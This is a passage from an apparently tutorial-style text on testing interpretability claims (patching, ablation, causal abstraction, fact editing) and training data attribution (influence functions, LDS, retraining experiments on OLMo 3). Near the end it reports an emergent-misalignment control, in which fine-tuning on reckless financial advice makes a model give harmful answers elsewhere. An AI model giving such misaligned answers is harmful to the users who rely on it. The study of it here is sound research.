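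Both teams accept that the patches change the output, but they disagree about whether the MLP direction is part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch might separate them. They find this unlikely, because the same argument would apply to almost any MLP that lies between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues think such directions are part of how networks distribute information, and that a good method should find them. The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on at least one point, because training can't have put information about names into newly randomised weights.

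### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can also miss a component that the model uses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

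Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference. When the experimenter removes it, later heads add 1.5 more, so the total falls by only 0.5. The model can manage without the head, but treating 0.5 as the head's contribution to an ordinary run underestimates that contribution by a factor of four.

In the well-studied name-choosing task, three heads copy the right name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured what each later head contributed before and after these three were ablated. Two of the later heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have raised. After the ablation they had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the recovery. Other heads act more like true backups. The copying heads normally reduce these heads' attention to the name, so after the ablation they attend to it more and raise its score. A later head can therefore mask the effect of an ablation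 even though its own function hasn't changed.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in several families of models, but it was incomplete, noisy and sometimes too large. When it is too large, removing a useful component appears to improve performance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the hydra effect as overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same outcome. In such cases, a null result from ablating one component shows only that the component is unnecessary when the others can respond. Path patching avoids this problem by preventing later components from responding, and ablating several components together can reveal backup components.

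### Several explanations that pass the same test

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence can distinguish it from its rivals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether standard interpretability tests can do this, using networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

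The researchers tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 interpretations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

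As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity either.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from added noise, so the tests could do little to distinguish between competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four operations at once, which suggests that a language model that performs many tasks may have fewer too. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

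Interchange interventions look like a stricter test, but how strict they are depends on the alignment map, the function that translates activations into the proposed algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the complexity of this function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

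- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because each activation still identifies the input that produced it, a sufficiently complex map can act as a lookup table. It can identify which inputs the swapped values came from, look up the algorithm's answer for that combination, and output an activation that makes the later layers produce that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

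Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. On the name-choosing task, a flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights. It even aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model. Testing on held-out data can rule out some false alignments, because the theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. But that check alone is not enough, since these accuracy figures came from held-out data.

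Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. The restriction so far seems reasonable for language models, but it doesn't guarantee a unique or faithful answer, since the MLP direction that DAS found in GPT-2 small was also linear.

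Jiang and Zhang found a related ambiguity in models of a more realistic size (*A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, 2026). They studied Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Its gates control how strongly each token is written into the summary, and open unusually wide at boundaries such as newlines and the start of the text. Jiang and Zhang call this the state sink.

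In the version with 2.7 billion parameters, they selected 254 "specialist" heads whose gates responded to the start of the text and to no other kind of boundary. They selected a second set of 254 by highest activation alone, and only 13 heads were in both sets. In the smaller version, the sets shared 11. They then ablated each set with and without the shared heads. The table shows how much more the loss rose than when they ablated the same number of random heads. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

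| Model and prediction | Specialists | Highest activation | Specialists without shared heads | Highest activation without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Heads other than the specialists also matter, since the other set did more harm in every row. But the table doesn't show two independent circuits, because without the shared heads, both sets did more harm than random heads only in the last row. Which heads mattered depended on the model and on what it had to predict.

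The experiment also shows that the gate signal Jiang and Zhang used to identify the specialist heads explains little of why those heads are important. Without the specialists, the larger model failed all 30 trials of a test that required it to retrieve a detail from a long text. The intact model passed all 30, as did the model with an equally large random set of heads removed. But altering the gate signal changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas suppressing the specialists' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

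### Averages that hide opposite effects

Another result from the same paper shows that an average can hide opposite effects. Jiang and Zhang ablated heads that respond to two kinds of boundary and measured how well the larger model predicted newlines. On Wikipedia articles, the ablation did 5.79 nats less harm than ablating random heads. On a more varied collection of text, it did 0.53 nats more. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 2.63 nats less harm.

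Effects can also reverse within one dataset without cancelling out. Suppose that lowering the neuron in layer 20 cuts the chance of validation by 50 percentage points on 700 messages about bereavement, and raises it by 30 points on 300 messages about work. The average change is

(700 × (−50) + 300 × 30) / 1,000 = −26 points

The researcher could correctly report that the neuron promotes validation on average, even though it reduces validation for three users in ten. Testing several steering strengths might not reveal this, because the average can rise smoothly with strength while validation keeps falling for some inputs.

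A reversal often suggests that the component tracks something other than what its label describes. A feature that encodes "the first name in the sentence", for example, would favour the right answer in half the name-choosing prompts and the wrong answer in the other half. If the dataset contained mostly prompts of the first kind, the feature would look as if it detected right answers.

Plotting the effect for each input shows where the effects differ. If the model samples its replies, the experimenter needs several replies per input, because a single reply can change by chance. She should also choose which groups of inputs to compare in advance. Dropping inputs until the remaining effects agree, or trying many groupings until one shows the expected pattern, can make noise look like a consistent effect.

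### Activations outside their normal range

In the two-number example, the patch produced the activation (0, 1), although b is 0 on every real message. Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small. The MLP's contribution to the choice of name differed only slightly between the two name orders before the patch, but afterwards the difference was large and had the opposite sign. The later layers were responding to a value they do not normally receive.

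An activation can be abnormal even if each neuron's value is within its usual range. If two neurons always rise and fall together between 0 and 10, setting one to 9 while the other stays at 1 creates a combination that never occurred in training. Checking each neuron against its own range would miss this, so it is better to compare the whole edited activation with activations from real inputs.

An intervention's effect can also be too large to show what a component normally does. In a Mamba-1 model with 130 million parameters, Jiang and Zhang set the gates of the specialist channels to zero, which raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than doing the same to random channels. When they set the gates to one, the difference was 26.62 nats. They take this as consistent with the specialists acting through the model's gating mechanism. But a model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have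 a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. The altered model must have been confidently wrong, so the larger figure is weak evidence of what the gates do at their usual settings.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues, who traced factual recall to the early and middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, also developed a method for editing facts, called ROME. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, ROME changes the output weights W of one MLP layer to

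W′ = W + abᵀ

For an activation x, a rank-one edit adds (bᵀx)a to the layer's output. The vector b makes the addition large when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, and a makes the model more likely to answer "Rome". In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit, as it should if it reveals where a model stores a fact. Edits also worked in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored.

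Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation later that year. Patching along a direction, like a ROME edit, adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the layer's output, so they looked for the single-direction intervention that came closest to each ROME edit. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, every score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model is certain of the new fact. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route through a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. The objection about training on a single pair of facts is weaker here because this comparison started from edits that ROME had produced.

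An engineer can change a model's behaviour through a dormant route, so a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the original fact. Another reason for caution is that editing one fact often failed to update others that follow from it, as Cohen and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues found in 2023. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still recommend taking the Paris metro to reach it.

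The tracing could still be correct despite the mismatch, because it measures which activations restore a fact in the original model, while editing shows which changes to the weights can override that fact. A developer who wants to edit a model therefore has to test the edit itself.

### What each failure does to a claim

"This neuron makes the model validate because it detects distress" combines a claim about effect (changing the neuron changes the replies), a claim about uniqueness (this neuron, not some other component, produces the behaviour) and a claim about meaning (the neuron represents distress in ordinary use). The ways a successful intervention can mislead undermine different claims.

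| Failure | Effect | Uniqueness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch opens a dormant route | Stands for the patched run | Doubtful, since other layers may offer similar routes | Refuted if the model does not use the route on ordinary inputs |
| Other components compensate | A null result does not refute a contribution | Refuted if another component can take over | Unaffected |
| Several explanations pass | Stands | Refuted | Undecided until a test separates the rivals |
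| The average hides reversals | Stands as an average, but not for every input | Unaffected | Doubtful, since the component may track something else |
| The activation is abnormal | Stands at the tested setting | Unaffected | Unsupported for ordinary inputs |
| Editing works away from the traced location | Stands for both tracing and editing | Refuted for the place where an edit can work | A successful edit is not evidence of storage |

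## How is a claim about training data tested by retraining?

Ablation and patching can reveal what a finished model depends on, but not which training data produced that dependence. To test whether the 3,000 counsellor-style dialogues cause the validation, the company has to fine-tune the model with them and without them and compare the results. It needs several seeds for each version, because a change of seed alone can alter the behaviour. Suppose five runs of each give these shares of validating replies:

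| Fine-tuning data | Five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| With the dialogues | 82%, 78%, 85%, 80%, 75% | 80% |
| Without the dialogues | 64%, 71%, 60%, 67%, 58% | 64% |

The means differ by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 23. If the company had done only one run of each, it could have measured a difference of anywhere from 4 points (75 − 71) to 27 (85 − 58).

Removing data also reduces the number of training steps, if the number of passes through the data stays the same, and makes each remaining example a larger share of the dataset. The company should therefore train a third version without 3,000 randomly chosen dialogues, as a matched control.

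In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a model with 152 million parameters that was learning arithmetic from web text and four kinds of synthetic exercise. They started from a saved copy of the model that solved 17 of 200 held-out problems and continued training with one kind of data deleted, using three seeds each time. When they deleted the same amount of data at random, the model solved an average of 148 problems. Without the worked examples it solved none, and without basic facts such as "412 + 6 = 418" it solved 126. Deleting either of the other two kinds of exercise made little difference (139 and 144). Deleting web text raised the score by 15, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 57%, so the gain may have come from the extra arithmetic rather than from the content of the deleted text.

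Comparing means can also miss an effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose studying how a dataset changes the distribution of outputs across training runs. Suppose that without the dialogues, models trained from half of the seeds validated 95% of the time and the rest 65%. The mean would still be 80%, but the company could no longer predict which rate its next training run would produce.

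### Single examples and paired seeds

Leave-one-out retraining applies the same test to one example. It usually fails, because one example among n has a weight of only 1/n in the average loss, while a new seed affects the whole training run. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores from runs that differed in their starting weights, data order or batch size, and found average correlations of 0.15 or less. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) also found that noise often dominated the scores. On two image datasets, varying the starting weights added more noise than varying the batches.

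Experimenters can reduce this noise by pairing seeds, which means giving both versions the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order, apart from the one under test. If δ is the effect, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and r is the correlation between paired runs, then an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level takes about

pairs of runs = 16(1 − r)(σ/δ)²

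Suppose σ is 4 percentage points and one dialogue shifts validation by 0.1 points. Unpaired runs have r = 0, so the company would need 16 × 40² = 25,600 runs of each version. With r = 0.99, it would need 256.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used pairing to measure the effects of single examples on GPT-2 small. They chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Removing a sequence left its batch one example short and the other batches unchanged. They compared the measured effects on 487 test passages with the scores from two TDA methods. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for their own method, LoRIF, and 0.36 for an earlier one, LoGRA. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test passages, so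 a different 50 sequences might change the gap.

Pairing may help less in a long training run, where small differences have time to grow. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch at step 200 of 9,536 with text that contained a 194-token passage. The passage was a true story about a person mentioned four times in the corpus, a similar story about an invented person, or random characters. In the fourth condition, they left the batch unchanged. Runs with the same seed had identical weights up to that step.

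Fifty steps later, models that had seen a story predicted it better than models that had seen the other one. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the invented story and 0.044 nats for the true one, and it appeared at all eight seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no advantage for either story. This suggests that the effect had faded for the invented story, because the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.025 nats. For the true story, a difference had to be 0.079 nats to have the same chance of being detected, so the original effect could have persisted unnoticed.

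These measurements were exploratory. Speck and Shepard's preregistered comparison used a different measure, the loss barrier. They mixed the final weights of an altered run and its unaltered twin in varying proportions, and recorded how far the loss rose above a straight line between the two runs' losses. The barrier did not differ detectably between the two stories, and pairing removed almost none of the variance. The difference between the stories had a standard deviation of 0.0277 across seeds, compared with the 0.0286 expected if the paired results were unrelated. One likely reason is that the runs had drifted apart. By the end, changing one row had moved a model's weights 44% as far from its twin's as changing the seed would have.

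The drift also affects which models make a fair comparison. At the end of training, one group's loss on a story it had never seen differed from the unaltered models' loss by 0.052 nats, more than either story's effect fifty steps after exposure. If Speck and Shepard had compared each group only with the unaltered models, they could have mistaken this drift for learning.

### Influence functions

The best-known way to estimate an example's effect without retraining is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review the derivation. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z for a model with weights θ, and suppose that training finds the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss over n examples. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that the best weights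 θ(ε) minimise

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the gradient, written ∇, is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss for a test query is

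influence = −∇L(query, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the query's loss is −1/n times the influence.

A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the approximation's accuracy. Suppose we fit it to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of (θ − z)²/2. The best θ is the mean, 4, and H is 1. For the value 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε is 6, and the predicted change in θ from removing the 10 is −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The error shrinks as n grows, because each example has less effect on θ.

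The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so that only one set of weights is best, and that training has reached it. Neural networks meet neither condition. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, many different weights can give equally low loss, and the Hessian H has no inverse where the loss is flat in some direction. Researchers usually replace H with G + cI, where G approximates H but never has negative curvature, and the constant c adds a little curvature in every direction. This matrix can be inverted, but the result depends partly on the researcher's choice of c.

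Zhu and Cangelosi cite two early studies of deep networks, by Basu and colleagues (2020) and Bae and colleagues (2022), which found that influence estimates disagreed with leave-one-out retraining. But some of the early comparisons were flawed. Leave-one-out effects are noisy, and in some studies the researchers continued training the finished model without the example instead of retraining from scratch. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this may measure the effect of the extra training rather than the effect of removing the example.

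Bae and colleagues argued for one of the two main interpretations of influence functions in deep networks, which is that they approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes what happens when someone adjusts the finished model to change one example's contribution, while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their original values. On this view, influence functions are useful but don't predict the result of retraining.

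Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions are more closely linked to training. They begin with unrolled differentiation, which treats training as a long chain of updates and calculates how a small change in one example's weight would affect the final model. They show that influence functions are a limit of this calculation when the target is the distribution of models over training runs, and the proof doesn't need convexity. This gives influence functions a clear meaning in deep networks, but it doesn't guarantee their accuracy for a particular model or for the complete removal of an example. The correlations of around 0.4 in the 2,550 runs suggest a real but modest link.

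### Groups of examples

Most TDA methods estimate the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the scores of its members. This gives the wrong answer even in the model with one weight. Removing 10 changes the mean by −2 and removing 3 changes it by +0.33, so the estimate for removing both is −1.67. Removing both actually leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

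The gap can be much larger when examples can substitute for one another, as components can. If any 500 of the 3,000 dialogues are enough to teach the model to validate, removing any single dialogue has no effect, so the individual effects add up to zero even though removing the whole set ends the behaviour. If the model learns a rule only from two examples together, removing either one prevents it from learning the rule, so adding their individual effects counts the rule twice.

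Arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They scored blocks of training text by their estimated effect on the loss for held-out problems. Blocks of worked examples were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5%, and their average score was close to zero. Adding up the scores would suggest that worked examples hardly mattered as a group, but deleting them stopped the model from learning to solve the problems. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the scores covered 100 training steps and the deletion covered eight passes through the data. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so removing them may have affected formatting as well as arithmetic.

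### The linear datamodeling score

Because single examples have such small effects, researchers usually check TDA methods on large random subsets. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. To calculate it, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each typically containing half of it.
2. Retrain on each subset with R seeds and average the model's output on one test query.
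3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the TDA scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by measured output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation).
5. Repeat this for other queries and average the results.

With four subsets, the results for one query might look like this:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Validation after retraining |
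|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 71% |
| B | 15 | 69% |
| C | 20 | 76% |
| D | 26 | 80% |

The scores put subsets A and B in the wrong order, so each is off by one rank. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6(1² + 1²)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

Real scores are often much lower. When Li and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-2 small, EK-FAC, an accurate but slow version of the influence function, scored 0.39, and LoRIF scored up to 0.34. A method that picked training examples with activations similar to the query's scored only 0.01, which fits the earlier point that resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

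### Correcting for noise between seeds

A low LDS may be partly the fault of the retrained models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, separate the output of a retrained model into a signal, which is the average output for that subset over all possible seeds, and noise from the particular seed. Let λ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal. Averaging over R seeds divides the noise variance by R, so the variance of the measured outputs is (1 + λ/R) times that of the signal. The noise is unrelated to the TDA predictions, so their covariance with the outputs stays the same. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

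observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three tasks and took the median over queries. For a method with a true correlation of 0.50, their estimates imply the following observed correlations:

| Task | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained from scratch (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 small fine-tuned on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
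| BERT fine-tuned on question-answer pairs (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The seed probably had less effect on the two language models partly because they started from pretrained weights. On the image task, a researcher who used one seed per subset would report a correlation less than half the method's true one.

To correct the score, the researcher needs at least two seeds per subset. The spread between models trained on the same subset gives the noise variance. Dividing this by the number of seeds per subset and subtracting the result from the variance of the averaged outputs gives an estimate of the signal variance. With this method, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. The formula applies to Pearson's correlation, which uses values instead of ranks, so Vary and colleagues converted the result to Spearman's by assuming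 that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The two correlations differed by no more than about 0.02 across 220 settings, so the conversion affects the score less than the noise does.

They also correct a smaller bias, which comes from the number of subsets. For M subsets, the expected error in Spearman's correlation is 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ is its true value and τ is Kendall's rank correlation. If ρ is 0.50 and τ is 0.35, the score is too low by about 0.04 on average with ten subsets, and by less than 0.005 with a hundred. Averaging over thousands of queries doesn't remove this bias, because it affects every query.

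When two methods are tested on the same retrained models, seed noise lowers their scores equally on each query, so comparing them is still fairly safe. Scores from papers that used different tasks or numbers of seeds are not comparable without the correction. The corrected score measures how well a method predicts the average model, so it can overstate how well the method explains the particular model the company deployed.

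### What a high score leaves open

LDS tests predictions about random halves of the data, but people mostly use TDA to find a few important examples. A random half contains about half of any large group, so LDS barely tests predictions about removing the whole group. Even for a group of ten examples, a random half omits all of them only about once in 1,024 draws. A method that predicts well for large subsets also may not predict well for small removals. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, LDS dropped sharply when each subset omitted a single example, though noise in the retrained models may account for much of the drop.

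Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with LoGRA on a corpus of 232,585 blocks of text, and LoRIF had the higher LDS (0.34 against 0.31). To test the rankings directly, they removed the blocks that each method ranked highest for each of ten queries and retrained GPT-2 small with three seeds. Removing the top 128 blocks raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the query text, by 0.87 for LoRIF and 0.90 for LoGRA, which was not a clear difference. LoRIF's advantage in this test became clear only when they removed a quarter of the corpus.

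Both methods had still found blocks that mattered. Removing the 128 *lowest*-ranked blocks shortened training by the same amount but slightly lowered perplexity, so the shorter training can't explain the rise. This is much stronger evidence about the top 128 than either method's LDS.

LDS also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the rankings unchanged, so a method could have an LDS of 1 and still predict a 30-point fall in validation where retraining produces a fall of 3. To find the size, the company has to remove the dialogues that a method selects, retrain the model and measure the change, as researchers did in the experiments in the next section.

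### The choice of counterfactual

Two TDA methods can disagree without either being inaccurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, treat influence as an estimand with three parts: a behaviour to measure, a change to the data, and the training that follows the change. Common methods make different choices:

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the example | Training that follows |
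|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Any output | Remove it | Full retraining |
| Influence function | Loss on the query | Give it slightly more weight | Re-optimising near the finished model |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give it more weight | One update to the finished model |

Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on a simple image classifier with a single best set of weights, for which they could calculate each version of influence accurately. The rankings of examples differed depending on whether they removed examples or gave them more weight, and on whether they measured the loss or the logit of the right answer. Rankings based on a single update were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on full re-optimisation. Poor approximations caused none of this disagreement. They studied approximation error separately and found that it grew with the size of the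 change to the model.

Removing the company's dialogues and replacing them also test different things. Removal takes away the distressed users' messages as well as the counsellors' replies, so the model's behaviour may change only because it has had less training on such conversations. Replacing each reply with a neutral one keeps the messages and tests the effect of the replies' style. Halving the weight of the dialogues tests how sensitive the model is to their share of the mixture, but if half the weight is enough to teach the behaviour, the behaviour won't change.

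Someone who has only the finished model can measure how sensitive it is to a training example. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) continues training from the finished model with one example left out and averages the result over 100 random data orders. It then subtracts the effect of the further training. The sensitivity this measures may differ from what the example contributed when the model first learned from it.

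An example's influence can change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. They confirmed the pattern by retraining without "dog" and tracking the losses over time. They also removed examples for short periods, and the effect was largest at the stage where the examples' estimated influence peaked. This is a toy network with a tidy set of categories, though they report similar sudden changes in influence scores for language models.

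The arithmetic experiments in *MathaMAGICal* show that an exact derivative can predict the effect of removing data well over a short stretch of training and fail over a long one. Lee and colleagues used MAGIC, which calculates the exact effect of a tiny change in each example's weight by working back through every update. Over the full training of a model with 86 million parameters, 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither of which was distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets each. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99.

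The rankings of individual blocks were also specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new rankings of the same blocks correlated with the old ones at 0.09 at most. The patterns for whole kinds of data did recur, with worked examples and basic facts again over-represented at both extremes. If the company's model behaves similarly, a finding that one dialogue taught it to validate would apply only to that model's training run, but a finding about all 3,000 dialogues would be more likely to hold for the company's next model.

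## What happens when the data blamed for a behaviour are removed?

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, published an attempt to stop a language model from telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training documents by how much each seemed to contribute to this behaviour, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained the model. They did the same for six other behaviours. Removing the top-ranked documents worked no better than removing documents at random for every behaviour except refusal.

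### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and saved copies from each stage. Between pretraining and fine-tuning is a stage the developers call mid-training, in which they trained the model on another 100 billion tokens with a high share of maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee took the mid-trained model with 7 billion parameters and ran a version of the fine-tuning that used less compute. They trained on a 1% sample of the data, about 25,000 documents, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones.

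They picked behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

- bold text and other heavy formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on politics
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- validating feelings
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour they wrote 100 questions, and another language model scored the answers against a rubric.

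Rosser and Lee ranked the documents with four kinds of method. In the simplest, a language model rated how much each document might encourage the behaviour. In the second, a probe trained on synthetic replies with and without the behaviour scored each document by the model's activations on it. The third measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on each document, and compared this with the shift on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was EK-FAC, a version of the influence function. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of each ranking, and later the top 25%, and compared the retrained models with models retrained after the same number of random documents had been removed.

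Using the probe to remove data seemed to reduce how often the model cited ethical frameworks. But that retrained model had hardly become an assistant, and it scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too. For the both-sides habit, Rosser and Lee also removed more and more of the documents the judge ranked highest. The habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed documents at random.

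The result for validation is the most surprising. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents, about 50, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and removing 2,500 documents made no difference. But the 2,500 may not have included all 50. The judge was told to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so it could have ranked some of the 50 low. Removing exactly those 50 would be a cleaner test of the phrase's effect.

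### A mixture with a known cause

A null result like this could mean that the methods don't work. To check, Rosser and Lee built a positive control, a case where they knew which data caused the behaviour. They used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary dialogues, which do not cause misalignment by themselves. Each method then chose 6,000 documents to remove.

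| Documents removed | Financial examples among them | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| All the financial examples | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Retraining without the data that the judge and the probe ranked highest nearly eliminated the misalignment, so the procedure of ranking, removing, retraining and scoring can detect when a behaviour depends on particular data. This makes the null result on OLMo 3 much more informative. If a distinct batch of documents had caused the both-sides habit, these two methods would probably have found it.

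EK-FAC, by contrast, differs from random removal by only 1.8 percentage points. Each figure comes from 800 replies, so sampling alone gives that gap a standard error of about 1.7 points. Because EK-FAC doesn't clearly beat chance even when half the data are to blame, its failure on OLMo 3 provides little evidence.

The control was also much easier than the real task. The harmful examples came from one recognisable source and made up half of the mixture, and each method could remove as many documents as there were harmful ones. The control doesn't show that the judge would find a few dozen influential documents among 25,000, or a weak influence shared by thousands.

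### Narrow training, adding documents back and removing bold

Rosser and Lee next trained one copy of the mid-trained model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though bold formatting and validation were weaker than after the full fine-tuning, and refusal didn't increase. Since a model can start presenting both sides of political questions after fine-tuning only on code, it isn't surprising that this behaviour persisted after the removal of the 10% of a varied dataset most suspected of causing it.

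Coding problems did not produce refusal, so Rosser and Lee used them to test whether particular documents were *sufficient* for it. They added the top 25% of documents in the judge's and the probe's rankings for refusal to the coding data. Refusal returned, and was higher than in the model trained without the top 10%. Together with the removal result, this is good evidence that these documents drive refusal. A stricter test would include a control that adds the same number of random documents from outside the coding set instead, because ordinary conversation alone might restore some refusal.

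The researchers also edited the documents, stripping out the asterisks that mark bold text, and retrained the model. The share of replies containing bold text did not fall. This is more surprising than the removal results, because the model was now training on plain versions of the same documents. However, the measure counted a reply with one bold word the same as a reply with twenty, so the amount of bold text could have dropped unnoticed.

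### Taught or elicited

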